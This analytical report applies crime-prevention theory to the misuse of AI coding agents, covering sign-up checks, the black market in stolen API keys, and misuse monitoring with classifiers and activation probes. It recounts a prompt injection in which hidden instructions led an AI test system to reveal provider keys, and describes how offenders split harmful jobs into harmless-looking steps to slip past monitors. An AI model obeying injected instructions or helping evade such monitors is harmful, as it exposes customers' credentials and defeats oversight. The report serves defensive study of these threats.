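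A provider that runs an AI model itself can still step in after a customer starts using it, so its duties continue after the sale. A company that releases an open-weight model is more like an ordinary supplier of a facilitator, such as a hardware store that can refuse to sell spray paint to a teenager but whose duties mostly end once a customer leaves. Such a company should check its buyers, decide which abilities to offer, and treat what people do afterwards as their own responsibility.

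A place manager has a continuing duty to run the premises properly. It sets the rules, decides who comes in and monitors what people do. It can remove people for breaking the rules, without having to identify a victim or prove a crime. But it has to supervise everybody, including the honest majority, and it earns money from the people it is supposed to exclude. When users reach a model through a cloud platform or a reseller, that company is the more immediate manager, and the provider depends on how well it does the job.

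*Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* classifies online places by how they come to host crime, with shopping sites as crime generators, underground markets as attractors, and weakly supervised social media sites as enablers of harassment. A coding agent's service seems closest to an enabler, since most of its users come for honest reasons and the amount of supervision affects what the others can get away with. The obvious remedy is better supervision.

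In general, a provider is therefore best described as a place manager, a role that fits most of the rows in the middle of the table. It also acts as the supplier of a facilitator when it decides how much hacking ability to release, and as a guardian when it protects its customers' keys.

Existing security advice leaves a gap that such a manager could fill. *Using Situational Crime Prevention (SCP)-C3 Cycle and Common Inventory of Cybersecurity Controls* assigns each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002:2022, an international information security standard, to one of the 25 techniques. Forty-six increase the offender's effort, 17 increase the risk, 17 reduce the reward, 13 remove excuses and none reduces provocation. Only two fall under the technique of controlling tools, and both concern software on the organisation's own machines.

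That is to be expected of a standard for organisations defending themselves, which, unlike a provider, have no influence over the tools an intruder uses. The exercise classifies controls without testing them, and the researchers say it is hard to gauge whether existing controls reduce opportunities for crime. Some of the classifications are also debatable. A backup, for example, both hardens a company against ransomware and denies the attacker the benefit.

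### Objections to the approach

Routine activity theory requires an offender and a target to meet. Yar (2005) accepted that researchers could adapt the theory's core concepts to cybercrime, but argued that they could not apply it wholesale, because space and time online lack the fairly fixed order they have in a town.

GTG-50014 partly supports his objection. The affiliates gathered credentials in bulk from all over the internet, and the victim had no equivalent of a neighbour who might notice a break-in. But the objection is much weaker against the part of the theory that concerns providers. An offender and a coding agent do meet, in a session with a start time and an account, and the provider's systems are present throughout. Online activity also has some pattern in time, and *Environmental criminology and cybercrime* (2020) notes that researchers have used the theory to identify the timing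 of large-scale attacks.

Survey evidence is less encouraging. Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, tested the theory on 9,161 people and six kinds of cybercrime. Being visible online clearly affected who became a victim. The effects of accessibility and people's own ability to protect themselves varied, while the value of the target and technical protection had almost no effect. Ahmad and Thurasamy (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes*, reviewed 24 papers and also found inconsistent results, which they attributed partly to poor measures. Some studies, for example, measured exposure to offenders by hours spent online, although what a person does there probably matters more.

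These studies examine which individuals become victims, and Ahmad and Thurasamy deliberately left out research on organisations, so they neither support nor refute the theory for intrusions into companies. They also can't easily separate cause from effect, because a person may install antivirus software after an attack, which would make the software look useless. Interviews with security experts, reported in *Cybersecurity Expert Perspectives on Data Thieves' Actions in Digital Environments*, suggest refining the theory by separating the choice of a target from the choices a thief makes during the attack. The ShinyHunters affiliates fit this distinction, since they often attacked whichever company their stolen credentials gave them access to and looked for valuable data once inside.

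State-backed offenders pose a different problem because they have salaries, patience and protection from arrest. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic links the Russian group that had agents rebuild its malware to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Defenders could once slow such a group by learning to recognise its tools, but Anthropic argues that automated rebuilding has shifted the burden back to defenders.

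However, the group used Claude for the rebuilding, so closing its accounts takes away that cheap labour until it finds another supply. A state can hire programmers or use its own model, so added effort will probably delay such a group without deterring it. Detection may do more, because an espionage operation loses much of its value once the victim knows about it. How much this limits the approach depends on the share of misuse that comes from states, which nobody outside the companies knows. Martin points out that Anthropic did not publish figures on the scale of the misuse it detects.

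The oldest criticism of situational prevention is that it ignores the causes of crime. Cornish answered that it takes offenders' motivation as given only in the sense that it doesn't try to change it. The designer of a measure still has to know what the offender wants. NSCR's *Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021) places situational measures just before a crime, after personal and social controls have failed and before the police and courts get involved, since their sanctions are costly and can conflict with people's rights. Better schools and jobs may well reduce the number of people who turn to extortion, but a company that runs an AI model has little influence over either.

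Cornish also saw an advantage in not having to identify offenders in advance, because situational measures can restrain everyone. For the same reason, they burden honest customers, though a provider can reduce that burden if it finds a way to tell them from thieves.

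## Account friction and the trade in stolen access

A provider cannot know what someone opening an account will do with it. It can only set conditions that are easy for an honest customer to meet and harder for an offender. The difference comes mostly from repetition. An honest customer gives a phone number once and keeps the account for years, whereas an offender who keeps losing accounts needs a new number, card or identity each time.

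### How the checks work

In a phone check, the provider texts a code to a number and the user types it in. Nearly everyone already has a number, but someone who wants 200 accounts has to buy or rent many. The check raises the price of an account without making its owner much easier to trace, except in countries where people must show identification to buy a SIM card.

A payment card makes a user easier to trace because a bank knows who holds it, although a stolen card leads to the wrong person. In an identity check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and often takes a selfie for comparison. This makes users easiest to trace because it gives investigators a name. In an organisation check, a business provides its legal name, address and registration number, so a fraudster needs a shell company or a real company's details.

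Regional limits exclude users in certain countries, probably more for legal and geopolitical reasons than to prevent crime. They still force an offender in an excluded country to disguise his location and find a foreign phone number. A waiting period restricts a new account until it has built up a history, so an offender whose accounts last a week never gets full service.

### What providers require at the end of 2026

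Anthropic requires every new Claude user to verify a phone number. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, the number must come from a supported location and be able to receive texts, and it can verify at most three accounts. Landlines and internet phone numbers don't qualify.

Identity checks are less common. Anthropic introduced them for Claude in April 2026, and its *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may face one when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. Users must show a physical government photo ID and sometimes take a live selfie. In June, a company spokesman said that the checks in Anthropic's new privacy policy applied to a small subset of accounts that it had flagged but not banned, and gave their owners a way to appeal (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026).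 By September, Anthropic could also require identification when it saw signs of someone reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail this check.

OpenAI uses verification mainly to control access to particular products, features and models. Its *API Organization Verification* says that OpenAI may ask for business documents, personal identification or both, and that a person can verify only one account or organisation. Applicants it turns down keep their existing access. OpenAI also occasionally asks existing users for a government ID to confirm they are eligible, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

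As of 2024, Google sometimes asks for a phone check before a person can create or sign in to a Google account. This is a general rule and is not specific to coding agents.

An ordinary subscriber to Claude or Codex can therefore usually start work without showing identity documents. Anthropic verifies everyone who applies for access to extra hacking capabilities, but that is a form of capability gating rather than account friction.

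### Evidence from phone checks on older services

There appears to be no published evaluation of sign-up checks at an AI company. The best evidence comes from other online services, and most of it is about phone numbers.

Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, studied the trade in fake Google accounts for ten months. They tracked the prices of 14 merchants, bought 4,695 phone-verified accounts, and examined 300,000 more that Google had disabled for abuse. Merchants charged between $85 and $500 per thousand accounts, which was cheap but still 10 to 100 times the price of accounts without a phone check. Older obstacles cost almost nothing to get past. Merchants could pay people 70 cents to solve a thousand CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell humans from software.

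During the study, the price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent, apparently mainly because merchants had found a supply of free internet phone numbers. In January, Google blocked some of these numbers and limited the rest, along with numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. The price returned to its earlier level. In a new batch that the researchers bought in April, only 12 percent of accounts used the internet carrier behind 80 percent of the earlier ones, though some used internet phone services the researchers had not seen before.

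The price of an account fell when a loophole opened and rose when Google closed it. This is fairly good evidence that the phone check was raising merchants' costs, although the study has no comparison group and account prices do not measure crime. The price changes also suggest that phone checks need constant maintenance. Anthropic's ban on internet phone numbers and its limit of three accounts per number resemble the measures that worked for Google.

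Blocking whole phone companies would have shut out many honest users. At seven of the eight carriers that abusers used most, at least 91 percent of registrations were legitimate. At the eighth, the American internet carrier, most registrations were abusive.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of more recent prices. Researchers collect daily prices from vendors that receive verification texts for customers, who can then open accounts without a phone of their own. The study behind the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive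 SIM cards and photo ID rules. The study compares prices and does not test the effect of any law, so other differences between the countries may also contribute.

These national differences in price give little protection to a provider that accepts numbers from many countries, because an offender will buy from the cheapest. If it accepts both Japanese and British numbers, for example, he will buy a British one. A provider could require a user's phone number, payment card and internet connection to come from the same country, which would stop him from choosing the cheapest number but would also inconvenience migrants and travellers. A rule in one country can also move the trade elsewhere. After Russia banned registrations by third parties, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications but continued to sell those of other countries.

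The Cambridge team also tried to open American Facebook accounts using verifications from two large vendors. One vendor's verifications worked 21 percent of the time and the other's more than 90 percent. The researchers attributed much of the difference to the type of number, because platforms can recognise virtual numbers but can hardly tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. Refusing virtual numbers therefore probably stops the cheapest suppliers but not the better ones.

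Neither study reports how many honest people the checks turned away. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, by Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues at Facebook, describes a way to judge each change to a check by how many fake accounts it stops and how many real users it lets through. The method needed 70 percent less human labelling than before and was precise enough to guide decisions. The paper tests the method, so it doesn't show how well Facebook's checks worked. It also explains why a company might challenge a suspicious account instead of deleting it. Across a huge number of users, even a small error rate disables many real people's accounts, and a challenge gives them a way back.

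### Who is deterred: a worked example

If an offender's account costs C dollars to replace, including any lost subscription fee, and lasts L days before the provider closes it, keeping one account running costs him C × 30/L dollars a month.

An offender who buys accounts at $30 each and loses each one after 15 days pays $60 a month. If stricter checks raise the price of a replacement to $90, he pays $180. He also pays $180 if the checks stay the same but better detection shortens each account's life to five days. Both changes together raise the monthly cost to $540, because their effects multiply. Friction has little effect if the provider never closes bad accounts, since the offender then pays only once.

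The table compares these costs with what three offenders expect to earn each month by using the agent.

| Offender | Expected monthly income | Left after paying $60 | Left after paying $180 | Left after paying $540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of junk websites that earn advertising money | $200 | $140 | $20 | A loss of $340 |
| Seller of phishing pages | $1,000 | $940 | $820 | $460 |
| Extortionist with a 1-in-50 chance of collecting $100,000 | $2,000 | $1,940 | $1,820 | $1,460 |

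The owner of the junk websites would probably give up at $180, since the remaining $20 is hardly worth a month's work. The other two would carry on even at $540. Friction could therefore end some of the low-profit schemes in which Hughes and colleagues saw growing use of AI, but it would do much less to stop the intrusions that worry people most.

Well-funded organisations are even harder to deter. Anthropic found that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to extract training data from Claude, and switched to another pool after a ban. At the illustrative price of $30 each, the first pool would have cost about $150,000, a trivial sum for a company of that size. The Chinese AI company Moonshot used a network of 5,380 accounts. These companies were copying a model rather than robbing anyone, but a state-backed hacking group could afford the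 same approach.

The example omits two things that could make friction more effective. An extortionist earns nothing in most months, so one with no savings might stop early. An offender who has to show his own passport also risks arrest, which may worry him more than the fee.

An identity check ties an account to its user only if the passport is the user's own. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes online shops that sell ready-made accounts, including a Chinese shop whose accounts seem to have already passed the country's real-name checks. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic disrupted, lured people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over the verified sessions.

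### Access that belongs to someone else

The worked example also assumes that the offender opens his own accounts. He can avoid every sign-up check by using access that someone else has already obtained, and there is a market for such access.

Sellers on the dark web offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 percent, as 龙 (2026), in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, reports from an interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group. The top subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, so one at that discount would cost $6. Some sellers replace a banned account without charge, which means that the seller bears the cost of the provider's enforcement. In November, Google's researchers described a service called Jet Night that sells unlimited use for about $60 a month and that they believe runs on stolen keys, according to David (2026), in *LLMjacking*.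 ("LLMjacking" is the theft of an organisation's paid AI access.)

The trade in stolen access limits what account friction can achieve. If stolen access costs $60 a month, stricter sign-up checks cannot raise an offender's costs above that, and the owner of the junk websites can buy access and continue. Stricter checks could even help the thieves by making verified accounts harder to get and therefore more valuable.

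According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, some criminal groups now aim only to steal AI keys and login sessions. They sell these to brokers, who supply resellers, and the resellers use up each key and replace it with the next. A stolen key gives an offender something to sell, computing power at the owner's expense, and cover, because his activity appears under the owner's name. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks.

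Most of this supply comes from customers' mistakes. People leave keys in public code, mobile apps and websites, and thieves search those places continuously. Malicious software on victims' computers is another source. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) reports a study by the login company Okta of one batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The batch contained thousands of login tokens that still worked and several dozen API keys. A login token keeps a user signed in, so a thief who copies one needs neither the password nor the second login step. Many of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon logins, so the batch does not show how much AI access was on offer.

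Okta also found sellers who use fake accounts to collect free trials and promotional cloud credit, then pass their customers' requests through those accounts. One service, Poison Claude, had almost 900 active users. Sign-up checks do work against these sellers, because they have to open the accounts themselves.

Losses can be large before anybody notices. Google's researchers found victims with more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a single day. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that thieves stole a key from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in March 2026 and used $600,000 worth of credits, and that nobody realised for weeks. METR was not paying for the credits, which may be why it did not learn of the theft from a bill.

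Criminals use some of the stolen access for further attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums.

Buyers have little protection in this market. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, GTG-50021, advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' own Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers. The risk of fraud probably deters some buyers, and publicising such cases might be a cheap way to reduce demand, though nobody seems to have tested it.

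### A month on stolen keys

The French-speaking activist described earlier, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran his campaign for a month in spring 2026 entirely on stolen keys. He wrote a program that searched public software packages for exposed keys and tested whether they worked. He spread his requests across several keys so that they blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

This access let him direct a team of agents that studied targets, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. He took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, including lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. He extracted about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. He also tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would have let him back in.

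Phone or identity checks would not have affected the thief, because he used stolen keys and did not need to open an account. The owner of a key or the provider would have had to notice that a stranger was using it. He kept going for a month, which suggests that this is hard to notice when a thief uses each key only a little.

### The group that wanted an unreleased model

GTG-50020 used to break into hotel booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or sale. In 2026, Anthropic saw it start targeting AI companies.

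A group first attacked a vendor that used AI to run automated tests. It hid instructions in material that the test system processed, which caused the system to reveal its credentials, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers. The group then used those keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets. Over about four days, it tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies.

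The group's stated goal was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. One likely reason is that a customer's key works only for the models the provider has opened to that customer, so stealing more keys of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Thefts from the few organisations that get early access, such as outside testers, would pose a greater risk. The group seems to have understood this, since it targeted companies that supply or evaluate AI products.

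### Protecting keys and sessions

Anthropic advises customers to guard AI keys as carefully as the other credentials that run their business, and to buy access only through authorised channels. Several measures can put this advice into practice, and the provider can help with all of them. They are a form of target hardening, with the customer's key as the target.

A scoped key works only for certain models, projects or network addresses, or up to a spending limit. This makes a stolen key less valuable, though it doesn't prevent theft. For example, a thief could not run up a $100,000 bill overnight on a key limited to $500 a day. The vendor that GTG-50020 robbed would have lost less if its test system had held a separate key with a low limit instead of the keys for its real products.

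Leak scanning means searching code and published files for anything that looks like a key. A customer can do this before releasing software, and a provider can search public sites for keys in its own format and cancel them. GTG-50029 ran the same kind of search to find keys it could steal. The provider has an advantage because it can cancel a leaked key as soon as it finds one, whereas a thief has to find the key first and use it before anyone else does. Scanning can't find keys that thieves take from private systems.

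Phishing-resistant login uses a passkey or a small hardware device in place of a password or texted code. The passkey or device responds only to the real website's address, so an attacker with a fake login page gets nothing reusable. This blocks one common route into accounts but doesn't address the stolen tokens in Okta's data, because those belong to people who have already signed in. Providers can limit the use of stolen tokens by making sessions expire sooner, tying them to one device, or asking for a new login when a session appears on a new machine. These measures irritate people who leave an agent running overnight, so providers may be reluctant to make them strict.

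Customers have a reason to protect their keys because they may get the bill for stolen use. Providers have less reason to prevent it, since they can earn money from it while the victim pays. Banks watch card payments closely partly because they often bear the cost of fraud. If providers had to absorb charges above a customer's normal spending, they would probably set low default limits and warn customers sooner. Providers would rightly object that this rewards careless customers, but many customers don't know, as providers do, that a key in a mobile app is public.

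No published trial seems to have tested how much any of these measures reduces the theft of AI keys. The case for them is based on how the thefts happened, and it is stronger for spending limits and leak scanning than for better logins.

### The cost to honest users

Identity checks are hardest on people with poor documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both reject expired IDs, student cards, temporary paper documents and digital driving licences. Somebody who has lost a passport, or a refugee whose papers are out of date, may have nothing else. Honest people can also fail by mistake. A developer posting on OpenAI's forum as ryanlldridge failed because he submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of his physical ID, and his organisation could not apply again. OpenAI lets a person who fails keep the access he had, while Anthropic bans a flagged account if its owner cannot pass.

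Regional limits exclude everyone in a country, whatever their purpose, and they don't reliably keep offenders out. The Chinese-speaking operators in Anthropic's report, who probably lived in Hunan, still used Claude. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers who illegally sell Chinese customers access to leading American models. Many of those customers presumably want help with ordinary programming, but their money supports a trade that also serves criminals.

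Some people need to be anonymous, such as journalists, dissidents and victims of stalking. Anthropic's identity checks go through an outside company, Persona, which holds the images. Anthropic can view the images, for example to review an appeal, and either company may have to hand over data if it receives a valid legal demand. Anthropic says it does not train models on the images. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* (2026) reports that users worried about the storage and reuse of their data. Criminals also steal identity documents, so even a careful company creates a new target by collecting passports.

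Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, argues that identity checks would not have helped when an attacker stole data on roughly 68,000 people from seven South Korean financial firms in autumn 2026. The attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool and commercial models, including Claude Code. The security company CrowdStrike traced him through files he had left open on the internet and thinks, with moderate confidence, that he may be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province. Avis concludes that an identity register would have done no better.

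That is a fair point about catching him, but a check is mainly meant to make an account harder to get in the first place, and one careless offender is weak evidence about the others. The case is a bigger problem for regional limits. If CrowdStrike is right about where he lives, he used Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it.

The least harmful approach is probably to ask everyone for a phone number and to ask for documents only when an account behaves suspiciously or its owner wants to do something riskier. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules already come close to this. This approach spares most people who need anonymity from showing documents, but not honest users whose accounts look suspicious, such as a security researcher working through a privacy service from abroad. Neither company appears to publish how many such users fail the check.

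## Monitoring usage to find offenders

A provider that asks for documents only when an account behaves suspiciously has to monitor usage to notice that behaviour. It also needs monitoring to catch thieves who use stolen keys, because the account belongs to somebody honest and only the way it is used reveals the theft. Monitoring works in stages because cheap checks make too many mistakes to justify accusing anyone, and careful checks cost too much to run on everything.

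### From a log entry to an investigation

A coding agent sends the model the result of every step, so the provider receives a record of the whole job. The provider can also log which account or key sent each request, when, and from what network address. How long it keeps the text depends on the product and the customer's contract.

The quickest checks cover one request or reply at a time. Anthropic uses versions of Claude, given special instructions or extra training, as classifiers. It runs several at once alongside a conversation, each to detect a different kind of harm. This suits a chat, but an agent may take hundreds of steps on one job, and checking each one with a second model adds a lot of cost and delay.

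Probes are a cheaper way to check every step. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A probe is a small program trained to recognise activation patterns that tend to accompany harmful work. It needs little extra computation because it reuses activations the model has already produced. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that outperformed language models as classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

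*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for detecting hacking, built at the AI company Reflection AI. The probe updates its score with every word or word fragment and keeps a compressed memory of the conversation. The team trained it on more than a million labelled passages from agent sessions. Some came from real use, some from outside suppliers, and some from an automated attacker that repeatedly tried to talk the company's model, Beam, into harmful work. In a test on 6,282 further sessions, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text of the same passages, caught 72.7 percent.

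The probe also flagged 5.44 percent of the harmless sessions in that test, which the team had chosen to be difficult. It flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, while Kimi K3, which judged whole sessions, flagged 0.03 percent. When the researchers replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam, the share that succeeded and went undetected fell from 8.27 percent to 0.56 percent. However, the attackers had not known about the probe and could not adapt to it.

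These results probably overstate the probe's performance. A language model labeled the passages according to the company's policy, and the team left out those the model could not label definitively. The test therefore omits many of the cases that a human reviewer would also find hard.

Some misuse is visible only across a whole session or several sessions. Anthropic has used hierarchical summarisation to monitor a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can read a short account instead of a long log. The summaries flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which nobody had listed among the harms to look for and which a classifier trained on known offences could easily have missed.

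Account-level scoring combines evidence from all of a user's activity. Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 banned accounts a risk score based on activity in Claude's chat app, Claude Code and the API, classifier results, and signs of known threats from Anthropic's own files and public sources. The number of suspicious techniques a user tried correlated with this score at only 0.27, and several low-risk users tried more than 30. Anthropic is therefore developing signals for how a user has set up the agent, such as whether it carries out many stages of an attack without a person stepping in. Legitimate security companies build similar systems, so these signals will flag some of them too.

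People then review what the software has found. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators work out what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. OpenAI says its automated systems may pass the most critical risks, such as a potential massive cybersecurity incident, to human reviewers.

Some of Anthropic's leads come from its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Outside information helps because a provider sees only part of a crime. In July 2026, Microsoft reported on a method of infecting the devices of guests on hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic had found the Russian espionage group using that method while directing Claude. Logs like those OALABS recovered could also lead a provider to sessions that its own checks had let through.

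### Why coding work is hard to judge

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers work much as intruders do, except that they have the owner's permission, which the model usually cannot verify.

Alfano and colleagues dealt with this by sorting techniques according to their purpose. They treated writing a security fix as always harmless and deploying a worm (a program that spreads by itself) as always harmful. Scanning a network or testing its defences counted as harmful only when the aim was malicious. In one simulated session, the user described destroying a company's billing records as part of a routine shutdown. The probe raised an alert at the instruction to overwrite the ledger so that nobody could recover it, but Kimi K3 did not. An administrator who was really shutting down the system might have typed much the same instruction.

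An offender can also divide a harmful job into harmless-looking parts. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, many of which split a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests. Given one harmful and one harmless transcript, monitors that judged the agent's actions would rate the harmful one as more suspicious about 95 percent of the time.

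But Pramod and colleagues also measured when the first alert came. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alert at message 71 would be correct but too late to prevent the theft, and one at message 1 would interrupt work that nobody yet had reason to suspect. On the split-up attacks, every monitor did poorly at raising its first alert between the agent's first commitment to harm and the completed crime. A language model wrote the agent's side of these transcripts and simulated its tools, so real sessions may be messier.

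*When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares having an agent refuse when it reads a request with having a separate safeguard examine every step the agent takes. The researchers created about 2,200 requests that would produce something harmful but did not state a harmful purpose, and had several language models confirm that the harm was real. They gave the requests to nine AI agents running in OpenHands, a software framework for coding agents.

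Checking each step caught significantly more harmful cases than relying on the agent to refuse at the start, presumably because the commands revealed what was missing from the request. A non-trivial share still got through. Results also varied widely between areas of security, so an agent that looks safe on one kind of attack may not be safe on another.

Xu and colleagues also tried a less demanding alternative, in which the agent thinks through its planned actions and their likely consequences before acting. This recovered a meaningful part of the gain without running any code. It would appeal to a provider because it comes before any harm, whereas with a step-by-step check the provider may learn a job's purpose only when the work is well under way. The researchers designed their requests to be harmful, so the gains do not show how many honest jobs either method would interrupt.

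### Why most flags can be wrong

Because offenders are rare among a provider's customers, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to offenders, and its automated check flags 95 percent of the offenders and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 950 offenders and about 10,000 honest customers, so fewer than 9 percent of its flags would be correct.

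Now suppose that a second review keeps 90 percent of the true flags and 2 percent of the false ones.

| Stage (illustrative figures) | Offenders | Honest customers | Offenders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the automated check | 950 | about 10,000 | 8.7% |
| Still flagged after the second review | 855 | about 200 | 81% |

The second review has a false-alarm rate 20 times that of the automated check, yet it improves the accuracy of the final list far more, because offenders make up almost 9 percent of the accounts it examines, compared with one in 10,000 at the start. However, adding the second review raises the number of offenders missed from 50 to 145 out of 1,000.

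The calculation assumes that the second review does not repeat the mistakes of the automated check. If both rely on the same suspicious-looking commands, the review might keep 20 percent of the false flags, and only 30 percent of the remaining accounts would belong to offenders. Reviewers therefore need different evidence, such as the customer's history, payment records, an outside tip, or the customer's explanation. At 20 minutes per account, reviewing the roughly 11,000 flags in the example would take about 3,650 hours, or two people's work for a year.

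Test results can hide this problem because researchers need plenty of harmful examples to test on. In the main test by Alfano and colleagues, 45 percent of the sessions contained something harmful, so most flags would be right. The same probe would raise mostly false alarms if offenders were as rare as in the example. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safeguards that try to predict harmful behaviour, uses an estimate that about 8 percent of real queries to language models are malicious. In its worked example, only 44 percent of flagged queries are malicious. The 8 percent estimate covers every kind of malicious query and counts queries instead of accounts, so it is a poor guide to how many customers are hackers.

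Nobody outside the companies knows how many offenders there are, and the reliability of the automated check depends heavily on that number. If there were 10,000 among the 10 million accounts, about half of the accounts the check flagged on its own would belong to offenders.

A provider can raise its threshold to reduce false alarms, but it then misses more offenders. Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 78.7 percent of a separate set of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 67.6 percent at a stricter setting. Among honest customers, security testers and researchers probably trigger most of the false alarms, because their work looks most like crime.

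### What monitoring cannot reach

Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their requests or the model's replies after processing them. Automated checks still run during processing, so they can flag an openly criminal request. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing checks for these customers examine each interaction separately. A harmful job spread over a week might therefore produce no alert.

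When a customer uses a model through another company, the model's developer depends on that company's records and rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires customers to agree to data retention and to data sharing with the developer before they can use certain models, including Claude Fable 5. A company that builds a product on another company's model has to work out for itself which of its customers are misusing the service.

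A developer cannot monitor how an offender uses a model he has downloaded and runs at home. A business that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers could monitor them, and probes would let it do so fairly cheaply. Alfano and colleagues added theirs to two programs for running models. In one of them, with an extra processor for the probe, the model's output fell by only 0.6 percent when 64 people were using it. An offender who runs his own copy would leave the probe out.

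### The 30-day rule and the privacy objection

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping requests to its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and their replies for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The rule also applies to customers with zero-retention agreements. Individual subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their data.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company stores conversations with these models to detect misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. Someone may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, each unremarkable by itself, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns also unfold over many sessions. Staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot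 alter records each instance. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

The French-speaking activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen keys for about as long as this period, though on other models. The rule is a precaution for models that Anthropic has not yet caught hackers using. It does not affect zero-retention customers on the older models that hackers did use.

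Businesses objected strongly. The research firm Forrester pointed out that the rule overrode agreements companies had already negotiated, with no way to opt out (*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, 2026). It also noted that the rule came alongside a voluntary White House scheme for sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring was now close to potential government access. The scheme covers sharing models before release, however, so the link is only a suggestion.

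The stronger objection came from regulated industries, where rules limit who may see legal files, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. A law firm cannot easily give a client's confidential papers to another company, however carefully that company protects them.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company offered in September. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen keys and send flags to the customer's staff, so no one at Anthropic needs to read the conversations. The company planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026 and let eligible customers use zero retention in the meantime.

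Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default retention period in November, and the temporary option covers only eligible customers' internal applications. The change is closer to an exemption than a reversal, which is how CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presented it.

OpenAI had announced a similar system, called Private Safety Processing, in August. Its software looks for patterns across related interactions without letting staff see the text. If the software finds something, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity, and uses that to decide whether to act. The customer can investigate using its own records and share more if it wants to appeal. When it announced the system, OpenAI had not yet published the technical details outsiders would need to check these promises.

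Both designs address much of the privacy objection, but they make the second review harder. Someone at OpenAI who sees only a category and a severity level can't tell a paid security test from a theft. Anthropic's customers can tell the difference, and a customer such as a bank has strong reason to investigate a stolen key or a dishonest employee. Relying on customers would fail if the customer were the offender, for instance a criminal group behind a shell company, so providers have good reason to limit the arrangement to organisations they have checked carefully. Both designs still require software to read the text, which may trouble customers who object to any outside scanning.

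### When watching reduces crime

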